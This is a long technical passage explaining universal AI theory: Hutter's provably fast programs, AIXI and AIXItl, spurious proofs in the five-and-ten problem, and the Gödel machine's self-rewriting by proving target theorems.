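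The ever faster programs in Blum's theorem also get longer and longer. Under Hutter's conditions, a program can have a good order of growth without being long. The shortest program p′ that the system proves equivalent to p*, however slow, can be given to M as the specification. The combined program is longer than p′ only by the code of M, which adds a fixed number of bits. The time bound of Theorem 1 still applies to it, with somewhat different constants. This result is Hutter's Theorem 2, and it explains the words "fastest and shortest" in his title.

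For example, if p′ has 300 bits and the code of M has 5,000, the running time of the resulting 5,300-bit program grows no faster than that of a million-bit program with a correctness proof and a good time bound. But a proof about a million-bit program has to include that program, so it is at least about as long. This makes c_p greater than 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. On any input of practical size, the million-bit program would be much faster.

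The length of the shortest provably equivalent program is also easier to study than the length of the shortest equivalent program. No algorithm can approximate the length of the shortest equivalent program, because it is undecidable whether two programs compute the same function. But a computer can list the provably equivalent programs and keep the shortest so far, which gives ever better upper estimates, although there is no general way to tell when the estimate has become exact.

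Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that M has no correctness proof in the formal system it searches. An inconsistent system would prove that a program which always prints 0 computes the same function as p* and does so in one step. A would put this program on the list, and C could run it and print a wrong answer. A proof in the system that M is always right would therefore also prove the system consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. Hutter's argument that M is correct has to come from outside the system. The combination of p′ and M is about as short as the shortest provably correct program, but is not provably correct itself. M could never put a copy of itself on its own list, and an agent that accepted only programs proved correct in the same formal system would have to reject M.

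## Choosing actions by their proven value

The algorithm M finds fast programs for a specified function. A robot looking for hidden depots has no such function, because the right action depends on a world it does not know. Proving that one action is better than another first requires a definition of "better" for an agent in an unknown world. Hutter (2000) gave such a definition, now known as AIXI, in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, along with a computable agent that uses proofs to choose its actions.

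### AIXI

In this theory an environment is a program that reads the agent's actions and prints what the agent perceives, including its reward. AIXI considers all such programs at once. A program q of l(q) bits gets the weight 2^(−l(q)), the same number as in universal search, but here it expresses how probable the environment is. AIXI ignores every program whose output contradicts the history so far. With the remaining ones it calculates which action a_k leads to the highest expected reward up to a final step m:

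arg max(a_k) Σ(x_k) … max(a_m) Σ(x_m) [r_k + … + r_m] · Σ(q) 2^(−l(q))

Each x is a possible perception, each r is the reward it contains, and the last sum covers the environments that print these perceptions in response to these actions. The maxima and sums alternate because the agent can choose its later actions after seeing what has happened.

Suppose that only two environments fit the robot's history. In the first, which has a 10-bit program, the left road leads to a depot with fuel for 10 hours and the right road leads nowhere. In the second, which has a 12-bit program, the left road leads nowhere and the right road leads to a depot with fuel for 30 hours. The shorter program is four times as probable, so the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The expected value of the left road is 0.8 × 10 = 8 hours of fuel, and that of the right road is 0.2 × 30 = 6. If the robot can first climb a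 hill to see where the depot is, it will take the correct road in either environment. The climb uses an hour's fuel, so the expected value of this plan is 8 + 6 − 1 = 13 hours. AIXI would therefore climb the hill without needing a separate rule for exploring.

Hutter showed that AIXI's predictions converge to the true probabilities in any computable environment, but only for the course of events that actually takes place. The result does not cover what would have happened after other actions, so it does not guarantee that AIXI's actions become optimal.

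No computer can run AIXI, because some environment programs run for a long time without printing anything, and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever print the relevant perceptions. Hutter expected that a program could produce trial actions that eventually settle on AIXI's choice, although nobody would know when. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that this is impossible in general. One reason is that when two actions have exactly the same value, their estimates can keep overtaking each other forever. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin ε of the best avoids this problem. With a modified definition of value for infinite lifetimes, they obtained a version whose trial actions do converge.

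### AIXItl step by step

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) worked out and rejected the obvious way to make AIXI computable, which is to admit only environments of limited length l and limited running time. The resulting agent needs 2^l times as long as a planner that knows the environment and tries every sequence of moves, and Hutter shows it to be superior only to planners of this kind. Such a planner plays chess very badly in any reasonable time.

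AIXItl instead limits each candidate policy to l bits and t steps per cycle, where a cycle consists of one action and one perception. In every cycle, the policy prints an action and a rating, which is an estimate of the reward it will collect from then on. Without a check on these ratings, AIXItl would follow whichever policy printed the largest one. Hutter therefore admits a policy only if a formal system proves that its rating never exceeds its value, in any cycle and after any possible history. A policy's value is its expected reward according to AIXI's mixture of environments.

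The procedure is as follows:

1. Before the first cycle, go through all strings of up to L bits and check whether each is a proof that some policy never overrates itself. Keep the policies for which there is a proof.
2. Discard policies longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining policy on the history so far. If a policy prints nothing within t steps, stop it and give it a rating of 0 and an arbitrary action.
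4. Take the action of the policy with the highest rating.
5. Add the new perception to the history and go back to step 3.

Suppose that policy A prints a rating of 12 and has a value of 15, while B prints 9 and has a value of 40. Policy C prints 50 but has a value of 3, so it has no proof and is eliminated in step 1. AIXItl takes A's action because A's rating is higher than B's.

A formal system can prove facts about a value even if no computer can calculate it. If rewards are never negative, a program can approximate the best achievable value from below by adding up the contributions of more and more environments. If a policy does this for a million steps and prints the total as its rating, that rating cannot exceed the policy's true value, and one can prove this from how the policy calculates it. With more steps, such ratings come arbitrarily close to the best achievable value.

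### What AIXItl costs

Schmidhuber gives the set-up time as O(L·2^L). Hutter gives it as O(L²·2^L), because he allows up to L² steps to check each of the 2^L strings. Each cycle then takes O(t·2^l) steps, since up to 2^l policies run for t steps each. AIXItl's code is short because, apart from a fixed part, it only has to contain the numbers L, l and t.

For policies of 50 bits and 1,000 steps, choosing one action may take 1.1 × 10¹⁸ steps, or 36 years at a billion steps a second. Proofs must be longer than the policies they are about, and with a proof length of L = 100, the set-up takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ years by Hutter's formula and a hundredth of that by Schmidhuber's. The set-up comes before the agent's first action, and the theory does not count it as a loss of reward, but a real robot burning a litre of gasoline an hour would run out of fuel before it could act.

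### What the ratings guarantee

Hutter's optimality theorem shows that AIXItl's rating, in every cycle and after every history, is at least as high as that of any policy that has at most l bits, takes at most t steps per cycle and has a proof of at most L bits. Hutter therefore calls AIXItl "effectively more or equally intelligent" than these policies. But a policy with a higher rating can earn less reward. In the example above, AIXItl follows A although B would earn far more.

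A policy like B may be very good at acting but poor at justifying its actions within t steps. Hutter doubts that a sophisticated policy can find good actions without justifying them in some way, but he concedes that the justification may not translate into a good estimate of value. AIXItl ignores policies that never overestimate their own value if this can't be proved, or if the proof is longer than L bits.

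The proof must also cover every possible history. A driving policy whose rating is too high only after a thousand consecutive punctures is rejected, even if no robot will ever have that many. Hutter suggests that a policy could instead check its rating in each cycle and print 0 whenever it cannot justify a higher number. The proof then only has to show that the check works, but the check has to fit within the policy's t steps.

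Switching between policies causes further trouble. Hutter compares it to taking over another player's chess game halfway through, which is usually very difficult. The guarantee also has a gap, because the condition applies to each rating separately. Suppose a policy sends the robot over a ridge with a correct rating of 30 hours. Halfway up, the policy prints a rating of only 2, although its value is still close to 30. If another policy now prints 3 for parking the robot where it is, AIXItl parks it. Both policies have met Hutter's condition throughout, but the robot has lost most of the 30 hours.

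Finally, a correct rating is only as reliable as the mixture behind it. In the example of the two roads, a rating of 8 hours for the left road is correct even if the fuel is actually on the right. The proof covers only the reward expected under the mixture, so the robot may still run out of fuel.

### An agent inside its world

AIXI and AIXItl act on the world from outside. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. Nothing in the environment can overwrite the agent's code, and thinking uses no fuel. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such agents "dualistic". A robot's computer, however, is made of the same sort of parts as the rest of its world, and an agent has to reason about those parts to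 rewrite itself.

Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct way of putting AIXI into its world, which is to predict actions and perceptions together with a single universal distribution. They call the result joint AIXI. Even in a very simple environment where the reward is always the same bit as the action, some sequences of actions keep the predictions from ever settling on this rule. These sequences are uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know if joint AIXI would ever produce one. Rescaling the distribution so that its probabilities add up to 1 lets it learn every deterministic environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats joint AIXI as an example of what can go wrong, not as a proposed solution. Wyeth and Hutter prefer reflective AIXI, which uses a special oracle to model agents as powerful as itself. But reflective AIXI assumes unlimited computing power,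 so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to its own code.

Other researchers left out probability and studied an agent in a world it knows completely. The world is a program U, and the agent is a subroutine A of U that has the source code of both. A looks for proofs of statements of the form "if A outputs a, then U outputs u", where u is the resulting utility, and then outputs the action with the highest u. Slepnev (2011) analysed such an agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, which was developed for worlds that respond to an agent's decision itself and not only to its physical effects.

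Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem. One box contains $1,000. A second contains $1,000,000, but only if a predictor expects the agent to leave the first box alone. The predictor in U works by running A, so one can easily prove from the code of U that taking only the second box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. An agent that regarded the contents of the boxes as fixed would take both and get $1,000. The proof-based agent can do better because it reasons about its own output wherever that output occurs in the world.

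### The five-and-ten problem

The same ability can lead an agent to a bad choice in a much simpler world. Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill, and U returns the amount it takes. Demski and Garrabrant's agent spends some time searching for a proof of a statement of the form "If A takes the five, U returns x, and if A takes the ten, U returns y." If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five, even though the ten is worth more.

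The reason lies in the meaning of "if … then" in logic. Such a statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. "If this robot has wings, it can fly to the moon" is true of any robot without wings. Now let S be the statement "If A takes the five, U returns 5, and if A takes the ten, U returns 0." The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that S has a proof within reach of the search.
2. The agent then finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and takes the five.
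3. U returns 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The agent does not take the ten, so the second half is true as well.
5. S is therefore true.

The formal system can prove each of these steps, because it contains the source code of A and U. It therefore proves that if S has a proof, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, it also proves S, so the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The proof of S is valid, and the formal system may be sound. But S is true only because the agent takes the five, so it isn't a good reason for taking the five. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. Further thought does not correct the mistake, and neither does experience, because the agent never takes the ten and so never sees U return 10.

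### What the agent has to know about itself

Step 2 depends on the agent's knowledge of its own code. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) gives the derivation line by line for an agent that looks up each action's utility separately. Such an agent must know both that a proof of "if A takes the ten, U returns 0" exists and that its search will reach this proof before any proof that the ten yields 10. Without the second condition, the same reasoning would also prove that the agent takes the ten, and the system would be inconsistent.

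In Benson-Tilsen's model, the agent's choice depends only on the true utilities and on which utility the search tries first for each action. The agent takes the five-dollar bill if the search tries 5 first for that bill and 0 first for the ten-dollar bill, but it takes the ten if the search tries 10 first for both.

Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that tries short proofs first and accepts any proof about what the two actions yield. This agent takes the ten, because the direct proof from the code of U is very short. But the direct proof gets longer if U has to do a long calculation before it returns 10. Slepnev (2012) points out in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* that the spurious proof doesn't need to include that calculation, so it stays about the same length. Trying short proofs first, an ordinary design choice, can therefore lead the agent to take the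 wrong bill.

Slepnev also constructed a proof searcher that does this reliably. His agent checks a proof from a separate program and takes an action if the proof is valid and shows that action to be the best. The program looks for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and that anything else yields at most 5. By the same Löbian argument, such a proof exists. The agent verifies it and takes action 1, although the alternative would have yielded 10. An agent with the wrong proof searcher may thus act badly on valid proofs, which matters for any agent that can replace its proof searcher.

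### Repairs and their costs

One idea is to tell spurious proofs from genuine ones by their length. A proof of what an action yields might count as spurious if the system has a shorter proof that the agent will not take the action. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which such a rule fails. Action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not, and action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that this action yields 10. If the agent did take it, Peano arithmetic would in effect prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it would then be inconsistent. There is thus a fairly short proof that action 1 yields 0. Peano arithmetic has no proof that the agent will not take action 1, so the rule accepts this proof as genuine, even though one would say that action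 1 would have yielded 10, since Peano arithmetic is in fact consistent.

Vladimir Nesov devised a more successful repair, called "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing utilities, the agent checks for each action whether the system proves that the agent will not take it. If there is such a proof, the agent takes the action at once, which makes the proof's conclusion false. A sound system therefore contains no such proof, and the agent never takes an action for this reason. This also removes the spurious statements. If the system proved both that taking the ten yields 0 and that it yields 10, it would also prove that the agent does not take the ten, which a sound system cannot do. Only the true utilities remain, and Slepnev's agent takes the best action whenever the system proves what each action yields.

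The rule requires the agent to establish that certain proofs do not exist, which no computer can do in general. Slepnev assumes a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers such questions. The rule also depends on the proof system being sound. If a false axiom allowed the system to prove that the robot will not drive off the cliff, the robot would drive off it. In an online discussion of *Decision Theory* by abramdemski and Garrabrant (2018), Garrabrant raised another difficulty. A prover that does not draw every consequence of what it has proved may prove "I take the five and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take the five", and the spurious argument can use the longer statement instead.

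Benson-Tilsen finds it unattractive that the agent deliberately keeps itself from knowing what it will do. He also leaves open whether an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule or delete it. But within his model, an agent that knows only the possible actions and utilities can be sure of the best result only if, for every action, it starts its search with the highest possible utility, which has the same effect as playing chicken.

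An agent without an oracle can limit its search and look for lower bounds instead of exact utilities. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* describes an agent that proves statements of the form "if A outputs a, then U outputs at least u" and takes the action with the highest bound. In the five-and-ten problem, the bound of 10 for the ten-dollar bill has a short proof. A spurious bound of 0 for the same bill does no harm, because 10 is higher. If the agent found a proof of a spurious bound of 1,000 for the five, it would take the five, and U would have to return at least 1,000. Since U returns 5, a sound system cannot have such a proof within the limit. The agent can still wrongly take the five if the limit is high enough for the proof about the five but too low for the one about the ten. Slepnev objects to an earlier design with a limit on proof length because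 nobody can derive the right limit from the world program alone.

Using probability does not reliably solve this problem. If an agent is certain that it will not take an action, the probability of any result given that action is 0/0, which is undefined. No real agent can be certain what its hardware will do, so in practice the probability is defined, but it may not be sensible. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It concludes that going right leads to disaster, because a damaged agent would do other harmful things too, and so it keeps going left.

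If the agent sometimes takes each action, spurious proofs may fail. Suppose it takes the bill it considers worse 1 percent of the time. If it believed the ten to be worth 0, it would expect 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 dollars on average but get 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 10 = 5.05. The belief would be false, so a sound system could not prove it. In the same discussion, a commenter called Gurkenglas proposed a version with an infinitely small probability instead of 1 percent. Garrabrant replied with an example of two agents that have the same code and get nothing if they choose different bills. Each may be able to prove that its twin takes the five, which would make the ten really worthless. Gurkenglas answered that the twin's random choices would rule out that proof too.

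If an agent explores with an ordinary probability, exploring can be fatal, because a robot that keeps visiting the cliff will eventually drive over it. Exploring can also give the wrong answer. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a security guard whose employer can read his character. The guard may get away with a single random theft, but the employer would never hire him if stealing were his policy.

The remaining fix is to return to the outside view, where the agent works out what U would return if some other program, such as one that outputs "ten", stood in its place. Benson-Tilsen notes that this gives correct answers in his model, but the designer must first specify which parts of the world count as the agent. If the substitution leaves out the copy of A that the predictor runs in Newcomb's problem, the agent again treats the boxes as already filled and takes both. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine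 also avoids reasoning from what it will actually do, by comparing two hypothetical settings of a switch bit that determines whether a rewrite takes place.

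## How the Gödel machine works

A Gödel machine is an ordinary computer that starts with a special program in memory. It continues searching for proofs while it acts, so its proofs can use what it has observed, whereas AIXItl finishes its proof search before its first action.

### The memory and the first program

Schmidhuber treats everything in the computer's memory at time t, including its registers, as one string of bits, s(t). The environment also has a state, Env(t), about which the machine may know very little. In every time step the hardware performs one elementary operation, which a fixed function F describes:

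s(t) = F(s(t − 1), Env(t − 1))

No program can change F. But the programs are part of s, so they can change one another and themselves.

Four stretches of s have names:

- *time* holds the number of the current step. The hardware adds 1 to it at every step.
- *x* holds the latest input from the environment, such as a reading from the robot's fuel gauge. It changes only after a program has requested a new input, which leaves time to copy the old one.
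- *y* holds the output, such as a signal to the robot's motors.
- *p* holds the software that is in control.

The initial software, p(1), consists of a problem solver, e, and a proof searcher, which take turns running, each with a fixed share of the time steps. The problem solver can be any known method, such as AIXItl or Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning from rewards. It keeps the robot driving while the searcher has found no improvement.

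The searcher tests one proof technique after another. A proof technique can read the whole memory, but it can write only to a scratch area and, through special instructions, to a few variables. One of these, *proof*, contains the proof so far. Another, *switchprog*, contains the program that would carry out a rewrite, and *switchbit* stays at 0 until the machine is about to run that program. Once *switchprog* is running, it can overwrite all of s except time, x and whatever else only the hardware can set. A candidate rewrite without a proof therefore cannot change the software. This restriction is part of p(1), however, so a later rewrite could remove it.

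### Computing time as a cost

The machine's usual utility function is the expected sum of rewards from the present step to the last step of its life, T:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(time) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here μ is a probability distribution over the environment's possible reactions, and the bar means "given the present state". Because s includes the software, u also assigns a value to each possible program in memory. Two states that differ in a single bit can have very different values if that bit determines which program runs next.

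Computing time directly reduces the reward in one of Schmidhuber's examples, where the task is to prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The reward is 1/t, where t is the time needed to find and verify the first proof, so taking twice as long halves the reward.

The formula changed slightly between versions. In the 2003 version, the sum ends at the *expected* last step of the machine's life. Suppose a machine receives a reward of 1 per step and has an even chance of living 10 or 30 steps. Its expected last step is 20, so the formula counts 10 steps in the first case and 20 in the second, which gives a value of 15. In *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, a shorter account from 2005, Schmidhuber ends the sum at the actual last step, T, which gives a value of 20. This difference matters because the machine proves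 theorems about the formula exactly as the designer wrote it.

### Six kinds of axiom

The initial software includes a routine that generates the axioms. They fall into six groups:

- Hardware axioms describe how s changes from one step to the next. For instance, if the instruction pointer (the register with the address of the next instruction) holds n, and no jump or overflow is due, it will hold n + 1 one step later.
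- Reward axioms set the rewards for inputs and the costs of actions and computations, and define how they add up. One states that the total from step t₁ to step t₂ is the reward at t₁ plus the total from t₁ + 1 to t₂.
- Environment axioms contain whatever the designer knows about the world. For the robot, Schmidhuber assumes the Speed Prior, a distribution that gives a low probability to environments whose reactions are hard to compute.
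- Uncertainty axioms are the standard axioms of arithmetic, probability theory and the handling of strings. One of them could be that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1.
- Initial state axioms give the contents of the memory at the start, for example that bits 7 to 9 of s(1) are 010.
- Utility axioms define the goal, for example with the formula for u above.

Together, the machine's axioms allow it to prove theorems about an uncertain future. Schmidhuber gives the example of a theorem that whenever certain bits of the memory and the input have certain values, a particular input will follow within 15,597 steps with a probability above 99.8 percent.

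Real hardware can malfunction, and the axiom about the instruction pointer would be false in a computer with a faulty register. Schmidhuber therefore suggests that a realistic machine should treat its own hardware as probabilistic. It would then have probabilistic statements about itself instead of certain theorems.

### How a program can contain its own description

The initial state axioms may cover the entire memory, including the routine that generates them. Schmidhuber explains that this is possible because some software includes a program that can print the software. A text cannot contain a complete copy of itself and anything more, because the copy would already be as long as the whole. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) conclude in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that a self-contained program can hold a full description of itself only in a form that it has to expand.

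Such a program uses one piece of text twice. The following line does this in English:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys the instruction writes out the whole line, although the quoted part matches only the words before it.

The axiom routine can use the same method. Suppose the initial memory consists of 10,000 bits of code followed by a 10,000-bit copy of that code, stored as data. To produce the axiom about bit 7, the routine looks up position 7 in the data. It looks up the same position to produce the axiom about bit 10,007, which is the seventh bit of the data. The routine can thus generate a correct axiom for each of the 20,000 bits without the data having to include a description of themselves.

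The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved a general theorem behind this method. For every computable function f that transforms programs, there is a program e that behaves like f(e). A programmer can therefore write any program as if it had access to its own code. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes Kleene's theorem as a standard tool for building programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions.

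A Gödel machine often does not need a complete self-description, because its proof techniques can read the software directly from memory. Schmidhuber does not require axioms for the whole initial state and expects many theorems about the machine's behaviour to be provable without them.

### Six instructions

A proof technique can do any calculation in its scratch area, but it can change proof, switchprog and switchbit only through six special instructions.

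*get-axiom(n)* appends the n-th axiom to the proof. *apply-rule(k, m, n)* applies inference rule k to lines m and n of the proof and appends the result. If the rule does not fit those lines, the searcher stops the technique. Each line is correct by construction if the axioms are true, whereas Hutter's algorithms have to check finished strings, most of which are not proofs.

*delete-theorem(m)* removes line m to free memory. Later steps can no longer use that line, but everything already derived from it remains. The 2005 account lacks this instruction, so in that version the whole proof must fit in memory at once.

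*set-switchprog(m, n)* copies bits m to n of the scratch area into switchprog. This requires no evidence that the copied program is useful, because copying it has no effect on the software.

*state2theorem(m, n)* reads bits m to n of the memory and appends a statement of what they contained and when. In Schmidhuber's example, a technique calls the instruction at step 7,770,000 and gets the theorem that bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555. This is how a fuel gauge reading gets into a proof. The instruction can also replace a long derivation, since a proof that starts from the initial state might have to follow all 7 million steps to work out what the memory contains, whereas reading the memory takes 5,555 steps.

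Some parts of the memory change while a program reads them. Reading the instruction pointer, for example, takes several instructions, and each one moves the pointer. The instruction that reads memory therefore first tests whether the bits could change before it finishes, and has no effect if they could. Schmidhuber compares this limit on self-observation to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. A proof technique may still be able to deduce the pointer's position at a given time by analysing the running code.

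*check()* tests whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem. It is the only instruction that can set switchbit to 1 and start switchprog.

### The target theorem

A target theorem has the form

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The symbol ⊕ means replacing the actual value of switchbit at time t₁ with the value in brackets and leaving the rest of the memory unchanged. The left side is the value of handing control to switchprog at t₁, and the right side is the value of leaving p in control, in which case the searcher continues to look for other programs. The formula omits the text of switchprog because it is part of s(t₁).

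The time t₁ must lie in the future because checking the theorem and switching programs take time. It also matters when the switch happens, because the value of a rewrite depends on how much time the machine has left. A new route that saves fuel on every trip is worth a lot in the first year, but nothing on the last day if the tank already holds enough fuel.

The Gödel machine avoids the kind of spurious proof that makes an agent choose five dollars over ten because its switch bit is hypothetical. The target theorem compares the values of two states, and F determines how the hardware would continue from either state, including one the machine never enters. A proof that switchbit will be 0 therefore does not make the left-hand side of the comparison arbitrary.

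However, Env(t₁) is the same on both sides. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem has filled the boxes before t₁, their contents are the same whichever value the bit has. The machine therefore could not justify a rewrite by citing the correlation between leaving the $1,000 box and finding the second box full.

The machine has to prove only what matters for its own utility. Unlike Hutter's algorithm M, it can adopt a program that fails on inputs it will never receive. In 2009 Schmidhuber also described a relaxed target theorem that uses ≥ instead of >, so it is enough to prove that the rewrite does no harm.

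*The Self-Improvement Problem* classifies this acceptance rule as a "proof-carrying gate". The rule reduces the decision about any rewrite to choosing the value of one bit.

### From a proof to a rewrite

Suppose that the robot has found two new depots, and a proof technique w is about to produce a better route. A complete run could go as follows:

1. At step 7,770,000 the searcher clears proof and the scratch area and starts w. The problem solver e continues to drive in its own share of the steps.
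2. w writes a program into the scratch area that would replace the old route in e with the new one. It calls set-switchprog to copy this program into switchprog.
3. w calls state2theorem, which adds the current reading of the fuel gauge to the proof.
4. w chooses t₁ = 7,900,000. It proves from the axioms that switchprog will still hold the same program at t₁ and that p will still be the initial software. It makes no prediction about switchbit.
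5. w proves that if this prediction is correct, the target theorem holds. One application of modus ponens then yields the target theorem.
6. At step 7,880,000 w calls check(), which recognises the form of the last line. There is enough time before t₁, so check() sets switchbit to 1.
7. check() reads time again and again until it exceeds 7,900,000. It then hands control to switchprog.
8. switchprog changes the route, sets switchbit back to 0 and returns control to p, which continues the search.

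If w had called check() at step 7,899,999, there would have been no time left to set the bit. The call would have had no effect, and w would have needed a new theorem with a later t₁.

After t₁, check() must look at switchbit once more and return to the search if it is 0, a step Schmidhuber does not spell out. Otherwise switchprog would run in both cases, and the two sides of the target theorem would not differ. The comparison begins at t₁, so it leaves out the steps that check() spends waiting. A technique that set t₁ a year ahead could keep the searcher idle for a year without making the theorem false.

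In step 8, switchprog could also have overwritten all of p. A program that overwrites the instructions it is executing is likely to crash. The machine avoids this because switchprog has its own place in memory and is already in control when it starts to overwrite p. As Zhang and colleagues describe the precaution, the program stores the new control code as passive data, redirects execution to it, and only then overwrites the old code.

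They also prove that the same machine can be built as a loop. In each round, the program simulates its own code for a limited number of steps and searches the record for a valid proof of a target theorem whose t₁ has not passed. If it finds one, it applies the corresponding switchprog. Otherwise it stays as it is. This loop makes the same rewrites in the same order as a Gödel machine and, between rewrites, gives the same outputs for the same inputs. But the definition of equivalence does not compare running times. Simulating a program usually takes longer than running it, and the extra time is a loss under the machine's own utility function.

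### The lever

In Schmidhuber's simplest example of a useful rewrite, the problem solver e is AIXItl, which has an extremely long set-up phase that earns no reward. The environment contains a lever, and the best any agent can do is press it repeatedly. The axioms are simple enough to allow a short proof that the machine should stop the set-up and start pressing the lever.

Suppose that each press of the lever takes 10 steps and earns a reward of 1, that nothing else earns a reward, and that the machine has a million steps left at t₁. If switchprog takes 50 steps to replace AIXItl with a loop that presses the lever, the remaining 999,950 steps are enough for 99,995 presses. The value with switchbit at 1 is therefore 99,995.

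If the bit is 0, AIXItl continues its set-up and the searcher keeps searching. The value is not simply 0, because the searcher might soon find another program that presses the lever. But suppose one can show from the searcher's code that it needs at least 1,000 steps to write out another target theorem and switch. Then there is time for at most 99,900 presses, so the target theorem follows and the machine gives up AIXItl.

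It is enough for the proof to show that nothing earns more than pressing the lever and that every alternative starts pressing later. The proof does not have to contain either number. Here the machine misses a reward every 10 steps during the set-up phase, which AIXItl cannot shorten.

The short proof depends on axioms about the lever, and AIXItl has no such axioms. A designer who knew that much about the lever could have written the lever-pressing loop directly. The example is therefore a poor guide to how hard such proofs are in richer environments. Schmidhuber says the difficulty depends on the task and the axioms.

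### Bias-optimal proof search

Schmidhuber suggests bias-optimal proof search (BIOPS) as the initial searcher, though the machine could start with a different one. BIOPS applies universal search to proof techniques. It gives each proof technique w a probability P(w). If the programming language has K instructions, a technique of l instructions can have the probability K^(−l).

Like SEARCH, BIOPS runs in phases. In phase i, it runs every technique w whose probability P(w) is at least 2^(−i) for up to 2^i · P(w) steps, and then undoes the technique's changes to the memory. To be able to undo them, BIOPS saves the old content of each memory cell on a list when a technique first changes it.

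Suppose the language has 64 instructions and a technique of five instructions needs 1,000 steps to produce a target theorem. Its probability is 64⁻⁵, or 2⁻³⁰. It gets 512 steps in phase 39 and 1,024 in phase 40, where it succeeds. The phases up to and including phase 40 take at most 2⁴¹ steps in total, which is about 37 minutes at a billion steps a second, not counting the time for undoing changes. If the technique had six instructions, the search could take 39 hours, and if it had ten, about 75,000 years.

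Schmidhuber proves that BIOPS has the best possible order of growth. Suppose that some technique w needs at most f(k) steps for a proof of difficulty k, whenever it starts. It succeeds at the latest in the first phase where 2^i · P(w) reaches f(k), and the number of steps up to the end of that phase is below

4 · f(k) / P(w)

plus the time for undoing changes. Since P(w) does not depend on k, this is O(f(k)). In the example, however, 1/P(w) is about a billion.

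The words "whenever it starts" are necessary because a proof technique may read parts of the memory that keep changing, so the same technique can produce a target theorem on one run but not on another. Some techniques can compensate by calculating t₁ from the current time, or by waiting until a certain input appears again.

Schmidhuber regards the dependence on current inputs as an advantage. If the robot drives up a hill and sees that the valley beyond has no depots, it can ignore every policy that leads there. The axioms may also allow a teacher to supply theorems through specially marked inputs. A very short technique can copy such a theorem into the proof, so BIOPS will try that technique early. Schmidhuber warns that this help may be dangerous, because a single false theorem could make the formal system inconsistent.

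If the first rewrite leaves BIOPS in place, the searcher can store the successful proof technique and reuse it for later proofs, as OOPS does with its solutions.

### Proofs about the searcher

BIOPS is part of p, which is part of s, so a proof technique can read the code of the searcher that is running it. The hardware axioms determine what this code will do. A statement such as "the searcher will spend at least a million steps on technique 17 in the next phase" would be proved like any other theorem about the computer's memory.

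Suppose that one of the 64 instructions is by itself a technique that loops forever. BIOPS still spends 2^i/64 steps on it in phase i. Another technique, v, proves from the code that the loop will never call check(), then writes a switchprog that makes BIOPS skip the loop and gives its steps to e. If the axioms also imply that e earns more reward with more steps, v may be able to prove a target theorem. If it does, the machine will change BIOPS, the searcher that found the proof.

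This is not circular, even though BIOPS is running v at the time. The proof treats BIOPS as a string of bits whose behaviour follows from the axioms, and it concerns what happens after t₁, when v has finished.

It would be harder to prove that the saved steps should go to a faster search. A faster search is useful only if it finds good rewrites, so the proof would have to establish something about theorems the machine has not yet found.

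### What the machine may rewrite

The smallest rewrite changes how the machine divides its time between e and the searcher. Near the end of its lifetime, the machine might prove that any further improvement would come too late to make up for the time spent finding it, and give all the remaining steps to e.

The machine can also change e alone. If e has stored memories of past events, the searcher may be able to prove that certain experiments would be worthwhile. The robot could then explore a side valley because the expected gain outweighs the fuel needed, even though it may find nothing and go on as before.

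Limited rewrites are often easier to justify than complete ones. Schmidhuber imagines an agent that has an empty fridge at 8:00 in the evening and knows the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to work out the best route, but it can easily prove that it will go hungry unless it leaves now. It should therefore change its plan for the next half hour and work out the details of the route and its plans for tomorrow later.

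Schmidhuber expects that most rewrites of the searcher will speed up some of its subroutines or change the order in which it tries proof techniques. With BIOPS, the machine can change this order by altering the probabilities P(w). If a technique of ten instructions became as probable as a technique of five, finding it would take minutes instead of tens of thousands of years.

The machine may even remove its proof searcher, for example in an environment where the best policy is to repeat one action as fast as possible and proof search only wastes time. In *2006* (2007), a survey of the history of AI, Schmidhuber explicitly says that such rewrites can be optimal. A machine that has deleted its searcher can no longer correct the decision if its axioms turn out to be wrong about the environment.

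The software cannot change F, but its outputs can affect the world, so the machine may be able to build itself better hardware. Schmidhuber considers a machine with a 100-year lifetime that spends the first 10 years building a faster computer. If it receives no reward in those years and its later reward is proportional to its speed, the new computer must be more than about 11 percent faster to increase the machine's total reward.

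The machine can also change its utility function and target theorem, but only if it can prove that the new versions are better according to the old utility function. A new function that merely assigned huge rewards would not pass this test.

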